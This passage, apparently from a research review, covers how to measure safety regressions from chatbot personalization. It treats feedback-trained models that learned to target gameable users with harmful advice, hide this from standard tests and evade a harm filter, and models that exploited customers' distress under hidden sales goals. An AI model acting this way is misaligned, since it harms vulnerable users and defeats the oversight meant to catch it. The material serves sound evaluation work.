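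A simple calculation shows why information about users matters so much here. Let *q* be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see. Suppose a harmful answer raises the rating by *g* if the user is gameable and lowers it by *l* if not. A harmful answer then pays on average when

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*.

If the model knows nothing about the user, the probability *q* that the user is gameable is 0.02, so harmful advice raises the expected rating only if the gain from a gameable user is more than 49 times the loss from any other user. If the model has notes that identify gameable users perfectly, *q* is 1 for them and any gain is enough. Training on ratings would therefore push a model with these notes towards harming the 2% of users who are gameable, while a model without user information would be pushed towards giving everyone good advice, unless the gain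 exceeded that threshold.

### Why the usual tests and fixes failed

Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models. Scores often stayed the same, even for models trained only with gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

The tests can miss the harmful behaviour partly because their questions contain no notes about a gullible user, so nothing triggers it. They also measure other behaviour. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one, and a model can pass that test while still encouraging a gambler to gamble. Reading random therapy conversations would work better, but if 2% of users are gameable, a tester who read 50 conversations, each from a different user, would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no gameable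 user.

The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the fix had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model could still learn to give such answers from borderline cases that got through. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder for a judge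 to recognize as harmful.

### Does this happen with real users and larger models?

Language models following instructions played the gullible users, and some of the situations were contrived, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real people rewarded harmful answers.

There is good evidence that some users rate conversations favorably even when those conversations could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users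 had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study is observational and doesn't show what a model would learn from those ratings.

Most people's feedback looks less dangerous. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. They often preferred agreement when the user was right. This weakens the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter.

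These averages include a large exception, however. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where recruited annotators choose among answers. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Both findings fit the situation that Williams and colleagues simulated, in which most feedback is sound but a recognizable group of users rewards bad answers.

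Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model targeted people only because their notes practically called them gullible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users whose notes described them as gullible. In another version, both groups started with identical notes and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users were gameable in these versions, so the results don't show that a model can find 2% of users from such weak signals. They do show that a model can target a group that a tester wouldn't think to check.

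The favourite-colour test also revealed a weakness in the judge. For milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the user's notes showed that the user was gullible. Without those notes, it would have underestimated the harm.

The third doubt concerns the model's size. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated the basic training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, but they report the 2% result only for the Llama model. Both families date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best models.

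Many recent models can use a person's vulnerability against them if someone gives them a reason. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in their instructions. Fourteen promoted the option the company wanted, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument for it. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. The models were following an instruction rather than being trained on feedback, so the study doesn't show that training on user ratings would teach them to target vulnerable people.

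Williams and colleagues also trained on user ratings alone in their main experiments, while a real developer would combine them with other rewards, as Han and colleagues did. Combining rewards should reduce the harm, but it didn't prevent a fall in safety scores in Meta's experiment, or the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Feedback training could quite plausibly teach a model to harm a small group of real users, but how often it does so in actual products is unknown.

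Training a separate adapter on each person's ratings could be worse. Williams and colleagues predicted this in a footnote but did not test it. In the calculation above, *q* is 1 from the start for an adapter that learns only from a gameable user, because there are no other users whose approval it could lose. But one person gives very little feedback. In Han and colleagues' data, about one message in 1,000 received a heart.

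Pooling everyone's feedback avoids that shortage but lets a few users change the model for everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model spread false information.

### No single model to test

Developers normally test a model's safety on the assumption that everyone will use the same model. That assumption fails when each user has their own adapter. If a million users each have an adapter that changes every week, running a 500-request safety test on every version would require 26 billion answers a year.

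*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines a smaller version of this problem. Organizations often download fine-tuned models that others have published, and must decide whether to deploy, block or patch each one. The paper evaluates nine versions of one small model and five of another, few enough to consider individually. A company with a million adapters would have to automate the decision or test only a sample. A sample can estimate what share of adapters are unsafe, but it can't identify which users outside the sample have unsafe ones. If training happens on users' phones, the company may not have the adapters to sample.

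Developers can reduce the problem by giving each user fewer weights of their own. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's full adapter with a code of eight numbers that controls components shared by all users. Its stated aims are to save storage and reduce the amount of personal data that needs protection. The design might also make testing easier, since a developer could test the shared components thoroughly and try many different codes. But each code still produces a different model, and a few of those models may be unsafe.

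*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* warns that safety results become less stable after fine-tuning, so a single run per adapter may mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reading safety scores alongside a model's abilities. An adapter that makes a model incoherent could look very safe because the model can no longer give usable instructions for anything.

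Adapters are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can switch one off and give the same request to the shared model to get an unpersonalized baseline. Training on pooled feedback produces a single model with no adapter to switch off, and its behaviour may depend on who is asking, as in the therapy experiment. To measure what the feedback changed, the developer has to keep a copy of the model from before the training and give both versions the same requests with the same user state.

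## Choosing which harms, groups and units to measure

The same conversations can show a regression or none, depending on how developers define harm, which users they group together and whether they count messages or people. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing measures in advance, so that researchers don't report only the ones that happen to show a difference. A developer who wants to release a product is tempted instead to report only the measures that show no difference.

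### Harm to anyone or harm to this user

Some answers, such as instructions for building a bomb, are harmful no matter who receives them. A judge can recognize these from the request and the answer alone. Other answers harm only some people. For example, a diet plan can harm a woman with a history of anorexia.

*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, measures how much the safety of an answer depends on the user's situation. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A judge model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client. The table shows the scores averaged over the three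 models.

| Whom the judge had in mind | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| A generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| A low-vulnerability client | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| A medium-vulnerability client | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| A high-vulnerability client | 2.9 | 3.0 |

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models up to five facts about the client along with the question. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the generic score. Even a full profile may not be enough. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested models that are now old and gave them the user's profile. The highest score for user-specific safety was 32.2, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 68.5 for helpfulness.

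This is a good argument for judging answers relative to the user, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their judge against experts, and a judge told that a user is vulnerable may mark down any answer. The scoring prompt in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) even encourages this. It lets the judge subtract one point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so up to two points of the difference between those groups could come from the prompt.

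A judge can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the user's situation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing standards.

The judge should have the same facts about the user when it scores the personalized and baseline answers. Otherwise it could find a regression between two identical answers, as the table shows. Those facts should come from a source other than the memory being tested. If the system failed to record a user's anorexia, a judge that reads only the system's notes can't take it into account.

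### Harms that testers didn't list

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that audits often assume that testers can specify harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harms don't change over time. For example, a user may at first like recommendations for food from their own culture but later see them as stereotyping, while another user with the same background may never mind. A test that uses a fixed list of harms and averages results over the group would miss both the change over time and the difference between users.

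Cha's argument covers harms that people can recognize and report themselves. It excludes content that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as slurs, for which a fixed list still works. It also doesn't help when users like a potentially harmful conversation, as some did in the data that Sharma and colleagues analyzed. Users there rated whole conversations, so the ratings can't show which answer a user liked.

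The system could learn what each user finds harmful. Cha objects that this would burden some users much more than others. People whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to correct it repeatedly, without knowing whether their corrections had any effect. They would also have to reveal more about themselves, often including sensitive facts. Cha suggests letting users mark harmful answers during a conversation and adopt descriptions of harm that others have written, so that not everyone has to explain the problem from scratch.

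Reports of harm could help a developer decide which harms to add to the next test. They are less useful for measuring how often harm occurs, because people who report harm may differ from those who don't.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose counting risky behaviours in a model's replies instead of trying to establish whether users were harmed. Their detectors cover eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, posing as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree with the user unconditionally. Checking replies reduces the need to read users' private messages. But a single detection doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and detectors of this kind would miss a dangerous diet plan that looks ordinary.

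### Messages, conversations or users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much the choice of unit matters. It estimates how often three signs of distress or dependence appear per weekly active user and per message.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
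| Possible suicidal thinking or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

A ratio of 7 means that if affected users send as many messages on average as other users, about one in seven of their messages shows the sign. The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 15. For suicide, the message figure includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, so a consistent definition would probably give a ratio above 3.

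These figures describe the users' state rather than the quality of the answers, so they are not harm rates. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80% in live use, but it gave no absolute rate, so the share of users who received a bad answer is unknown.

The share of users who get a harmful answer rises when people use the product more. Suppose each message has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer. If personalization makes people send 30 messages a week instead of 20, the share of users who get at least one harmful answer each week rises from 2.0% to 3.0%. Only the rate per message, which stays at 1 in 1,000, shows that the model's answers haven't become more harmful.

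The best unit of measurement depends on the harm. A single message is usually enough for dangerous instructions, since one answer can do the damage. A conversation is better for a growing delusion because, as OpenAI points out, signs of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time. For harms that build up through memory, such as emotional dependence, the natural unit is the user over a fixed period.

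A tester who judges each message and records its conversation and user can later report results by message, conversation or user. Whole conversations also need to be judged, since a series of acceptable answers can be harmful together. The records will not be independent. In conversations involving delusions, Akpinar and colleagues found that after a reply showing one of the behaviours they studied, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same behaviour.

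### What each grouping requires testers to know

Demographic groups are the most familiar choice, but a company may not know its users' ethnicity or religion. Guessing from names makes real differences look smaller, as *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) explains, because each guessed group includes members of the others. Suppose the harm rate is 5% in one group and 1% in another, and a fifth of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other. The measured rates will be

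0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2% and 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%,

so a gap of 4 points looks like one of 2.4. With more than two groups, the error can go in either direction.

Names can also signal several things at once. Abeliuk and colleagues note that María Quispe signals both ethnicity and social status. They distinguish between names and similar markers, writing style, and identities that users state outright, and suggest that a chatbot's memory can contain all three. Stated identities are clearer than names, but testers have them only for users who chose to mention them.

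Grouping by vulnerability fits user-relative harm better. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study considered people's finances, health, social support and access to resources, and classed someone as highly vulnerable if they had several problems at once. Testers can do this easily with invented users, because they write the profiles themselves, but grouping real users this way means collecting some of the most sensitive information a company can hold.

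A third option, which requires no new data, is to group users by what the system remembers about them. This grouping reflects a known cause of harm, since Guo and colleagues found that harm rates rose mainly for requests close to the theme of the memories. A tester could look separately at users whose memories mention illness, money trouble or loneliness.

Groups based on users' stored memories include only people whose problems the system recorded. Because OpenAI discourages ChatGPT from storing health details, many users with an eating disorder would be missing from the eating disorder group. If an update causes the system to store fewer memories about depression, the depression group will also shrink, and its harm rate may change because different people are in it. Testers can avoid this by grouping users by the memories they had before the update.

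A single sample can sometimes cover several groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws one sample of viewed content a day and breaks it down by country, part of the site and other features. A small group will still have few cases in such a sample, and the breakdown will miss some affected groups because nobody thought to name them.

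### Average, worst group or upper tail

After choosing the groups, a tester has to decide how to summarize the results. In the earlier hypothetical example, an update raised the harm rate from 0.1% to 5% for 1% of users and left it at 0.1% for everyone else. The table shows three ways to summarize that change.

| Summary | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 0.1% | 0.149% | 1.5 times |
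| Average over the worst-off 5% of users | 0.1% | 1.08% | 11 times |
| Average over the affected group | 0.1% | 5% | 50 times |

A safety regression shows most clearly in the group with the highest rate of harm, but only if the tester has identified that group. The tester also has to allow for chance, because the highest of many group rates will often be high by luck.

Conditional value at risk measures the upper tail by averaging over the worst-off 5%. It seems like a good compromise because it doesn't require naming a group. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) used it in *SHARP* to compare 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive topics, and argued that averages hide important differences. Their results support this only weakly, because ranking the models by average risk instead of tail risk changes the order of only two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were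 nearly tied. They also averaged over the worst prompts, whereas a test of personalization needs to average over the worst-off users.

A tail over users has a more serious problem when harms are rare. The table uses each user's true harm rate, which nobody can observe. If a tester sees 30 conversations per user, about 3.0% of users will have at least one harmful conversation before the update, and 3.7% after it. Both figures are below 5%, so the worst-off 5% in the data will include every user with a harmful conversation, plus some with none. Their average harm rate is therefore 20 times the overall average, or 2% before the update and 2.98% after it. Both averages rise by the same factor of about 1.5, so the tail tells the tester nothing that the overall average doesn't.

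Counting users with repeated harm works better. In the same example, the number of users with two or more harmful conversations rises from about 4 in 10,000 to 49 in 10,000, assuming each user's conversations are independent. The contrast would be smaller if some users already had repeated harm before the update. Even then, the count would still detect harm concentrated on a few people, and the tester wouldn't need to know who they are.

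### When most of the judge's flags are wrong

All these measures depend on the judge's accuracy. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) but also flags 1% of harmless answers (its false positive rate). Out of 100,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct, and the measured harm rate is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true rate.

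False positives matter much more than missed cases when harm is this rare. Dobi and colleagues note that even a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while still requiring the judge to catch enough real cases.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula can correct the result. Let *θ* be the true harm rate, *p* the measured rate, *r* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The judge flags a share *r* of harmful answers and a share *f* of harmless ones, so

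*p* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), which gives *θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate, *f*. If the tester believed *f* was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected harm rate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If the tester believed *f* was 1.1%, the corrected harm rate would be negative.

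A tester estimates *r* and *f* by having people label a sample of answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. It rests on the approximate variance of the corrected rate,

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] / (*r* − *f*)²,

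where the judge scores *n* answers and people label *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful ones. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. When harm is rare, *θ*² makes the third term tiny, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from *f*. Even with 38,000 harmless answers labeled by people, the 95% interval in the example would extend about 0.11 percentage points either way, which is more than the harm rate itself.

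Having people check the flags takes much less work. Reviewers who read all 1,089 would find the 90 real cases, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the right total of 100. The false positive rate no longer matters, though the tester still needs a good estimate of the sensitivity. Human reviewers aren't perfect either. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers in sensitive mental health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

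### How judge error creates or hides a regression

A judge's errors do more damage to a comparison if they differ between the two sides. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the distortion. For each side, the judge adds a bias of

*b* = *f*(1 − *θ*) − (1 − *r*)*θ*,

which is the false positives minus the missed cases, as a share of all answers. The measured difference equals the true difference plus the bias on one side minus the bias on the other.

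Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers for most users, but 3% for users with a past eating disorder. It will report a gap of about 2 points between the groups even if both are equally safe. But it won't report a false regression within either group if it makes the same errors on personalized and baseline answers. Lower sensitivity for one group, however, hides part of a real regression. A judge that catches half as many harmful answers for that group will show only about half of the increase.

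The judge may also treat personalized answers differently. It might be more likely to flag an answer that mentions the user's illness, or less likely to flag one that repeats an innocent reason for the request. The table gives two invented examples for users with a past eating disorder, with the judge's sensitivity held at 90% throughout.

| | True harm rate, baseline → personalized | False positive rate, baseline → personalized | Measured harm rate, baseline → personalized |
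|---|---|---|---|
| False regression | 0.1% → 0.1% | 1% → 1.3% | 1.09% → 1.39% |
| Hidden regression | 0.1% → 0.4% | 1% → 0.73% | 1.09% → 1.09% |

Crayton found a distortion of this kind between prompts, though not between groups of users. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then follow-up prompts that pressured them in different ways. An automatic scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts, although the samples were too small to show that the underlying rates differed. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, according to labels from a second model used as the reference. No people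 checked either set of labels.

It isn't clear how often judges make more errors for some groups than for others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared models' labels with those of people from different demographic groups and found mostly similar error rates. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time, but no difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The type of harm may matter more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer was a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity.

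The correction formula helps only if the tester estimates the judge's error rates separately for each side of the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can make the better one look worse. Separate estimates require even more labeled answers, so it is again more practical to have people check the flagged answers without knowing which were personalized. In the first example in the table, they would find 90 harmful answers per 100,000 on each side, and the false regression would disappear. In the second, they would find 90 on the baseline side and 360 on the personalized side, although the judge had flagged almost the same number on both.

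## How many users a test needs, and what cannot be tested

A regression that affects only untested users will go undetected, even with a perfect judge. The number of users a test needs depends mostly on how rare the harm is, how much personalization increases its rate, and how small the affected group is. The calculations below use one conversation per user and assume that users' outcomes are independent. Additional conversations with the same user usually add less information than conversations with new users, so testers who include them have to correct for the design effect.

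### When a test finds no harm

If the true harm rate is *θ*, a team that tests *n* users has a probability of (1 − *θ*)ⁿ of finding no harm at all. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *θ*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *θ* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives it for samples of more than 30. A team that wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

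If a team tests 100,000 users and finds no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.003%. But a group that makes up 1% of users has only about 1,000 members in that sample, so its upper bound is 0.3%. If 12 million members of the group each have one conversation with the deployed model, up to 36,000 of those conversations could be harmful without contradicting the test result. To lower the group's bound to 0.01%, the team would need to test 30,000 of its members, which would require about 3 million users if they were drawn at random.

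The bound also depends on how well the team detects harm. If its judge catches only half of harmful answers, the group's bound doubles to 0.6%. According to the medical guide, researchers should ask how thorough the methods were and how long the study followed its patients. A test with one conversation per user can't rule out emotional dependence that takes months to develop.

The test also has to resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test requests scored 0.18 with one another on one measure of textual similarity, but only 0.057 with the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests match requests from people who intend harm. Tests with invented memories may also differ from real use.

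Readers can work out a bound only if the developer reports what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 report, which lists 4 of 328 prompts as flagged. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, so readers cannot tell from the report what share of the answers was harmful.

The rule of three applies only when a test finds no harm, but some harms occur with or without the thing being tested. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have given an upper bound of 2.4 cases per 1,000 patients. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Chatbot testers face a similar problem because the unpersonalized model also gives some harmful answers.

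### Comparing two rare rates

Let *p*₁ be the harm rate without personalization and *p*₂ the rate with it. If the team uses different users for each side of the comparison, the number it needs on each side is approximately

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution and set the false alarm rate and the power. For a 5% false alarm rate in a test that looks only for increases, *z*ₐ is 1.645. For 80% power, *z*ᵦ is 0.842. The first factor is then about 6.18. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the team needs

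6.18 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 18,500 users on each side.

The table applies the same formula to other increases. Its last column shows how many users a team must sample at random to include enough members of a group that makes up 1% of users.

| Harm rate rises from 0.1% to | Group members on each side | Random users on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1.3 million | 130 million |
| 0.15% | 62,000 | 6.2 million |
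| 0.2% | 18,500 | 1.85 million |
| 0.5% | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| 1% | 830 | 83,000 |
| 5% | 125 | 12,500 |

The last rows are approximate because the formula is less accurate when one side has very few harmful cases. For the rise to 5%, an exact test needs about 150 group members on each side instead of 125. A team could find 150 members among 15,000 random users. If it measured only the average over all users, which rises from 0.1% to 0.149%, it would need about 64,000 users on each side.

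To detect a doubling in the rate of harm, the test needs about 56 harmful cases in total across both sides of the comparison, however rare the harm is. If the harm is ten times rarer, the team has to test ten times as many users to collect those cases.

Judge errors can sharply increase the number of users a test needs. The judge from the earlier example catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With this judge, the doubling in harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the share of flagged answers only from 1.09% to 1.18%, so the team needs about 175,000 users on each side instead of 18,500. If people check the flags and remove the false ones, the number falls to about 20,600.

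Standard safety tests have too few prompts to reliably detect small changes in the harm rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. AdvBench has 520 prompts and 22.6% power to detect that fall. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts and 59.3% power. A paired test, which gives the model the same request with and without the user state, often needs fewer prompts.

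### How much a clean result can prove

A clean result should make a tester more confident that a model is safe. Kaur measures this increase in confidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.

Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.05%. The probability of no harmful answers on 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, for the unsafe model and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%, for the acceptable one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.77. A tester who started out thinking the two equally likely and then saw no harmful answers would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

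The same 520 prompts give much stronger evidence about a common harm. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 7%. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean trials a tester needs when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate.

| Effect of a clean result | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
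|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur bases the choice of row on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, release makes sense only if a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100.

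No practical test is large enough for very rare harms. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds for any unsafe rate below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

This limit is much higher for small groups. Among 100,000 random users, a group that makes up 1% has 1,000 members, and its limit is 0.14%. A clean result therefore can't halve the odds that the group's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

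Kaur assumes 100,000 conversations, but a company with a billion users could examine far more. With 10 million conversations, the limit for the 1% group would be 0.0014%. But a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would then produce about 100,000 false flags for people to check.

A single harmful answer can be stronger evidence than a clean result. In the example where an unsafe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05% of the time, one harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence that the model is acceptable, because a tester would expect about five from an unsafe model and between two and three from an acceptable one.

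### Getting more from each trial

Testers can also choose trials that better separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an expert runs a campaign of attacks, adapting each attempt to the last, and such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, an ordinary benchmark needs about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much.

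The campaign's success rate against acceptable models matters just as much. If it also breaks 85% of those, a failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and a developer would have to estimate the real rates by testing models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts.

Tests like PersistBench search for the memories most likely to make a model fail. Without results from a model known to be safe in real use, it is hard to say what a high failure rate on these tests means for users.

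Developers can also estimate more efficiently how often a single request produces a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely next word at every step. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

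Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500, each of them 1,000 times as likely as under the original model. The estimated harm rate of the original is

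(50/500) × (1/1,000) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one such failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. It requires control over the model's internals, so outside auditors usually can't use it on a closed model.

The reduction applies to the number of answers per request, not the number of users. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Adding a different user's memories may change it as much, so a precise estimate for one user could be badly wrong for another. The researchers were also able to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they hadn't tested. A similar method might work for untested users, but that would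 need separate evidence.

### The smallest gain of any group

A company that asks people for personal information may want to claim that every group benefits from sharing it. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, express this claim as a number called the benefit of personalization. For harm rates, it is

*γ* = minimum over all groups of (harm rate without personalization − harm rate with it).

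The benefit of personalization is the smallest gain of any group. If it is positive, every group gains at least that much, while a negative benefit means personalization makes at least one group worse off, even if it helps people on average. In the earlier invented example, the new version's benefit is −3 per 1,000, because personalization raised the harm rate from 2 to 5 per 1,000 for users with a past eating disorder and left it unchanged for everyone else.

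The number measures only change. A group that gets many harmful answers from both versions can still have a gain of zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed the measure for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will have a stroke. There is good evidence that personalizing such models can help overall but hurt some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex lowered the model's overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

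Those two increases amount to about three more errors among 123 women and one more among 49 men. They were measured on the patients used to train the model, although the researchers say the effects also appeared in test data. In a larger example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, with 24,720 people in the test data, personalization lowered the overall error by 0.2 percentage points but raised it by 2.8 points in a group of 667.

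Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a standard type of model on six medical datasets. In four of them, at least one group would have had significantly fewer errors with the unpersonalized model or with predictions meant for another group. The significance level was 10%, which allows more false alarms than the usual 5%. For some other groups, the sample was too small to show a gain or a loss.

When personalization clearly harms a group, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving that group the unpersonalized model. A chatbot developer could do the same if it can identify the group's members.

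### Why 8 billion people are not enough

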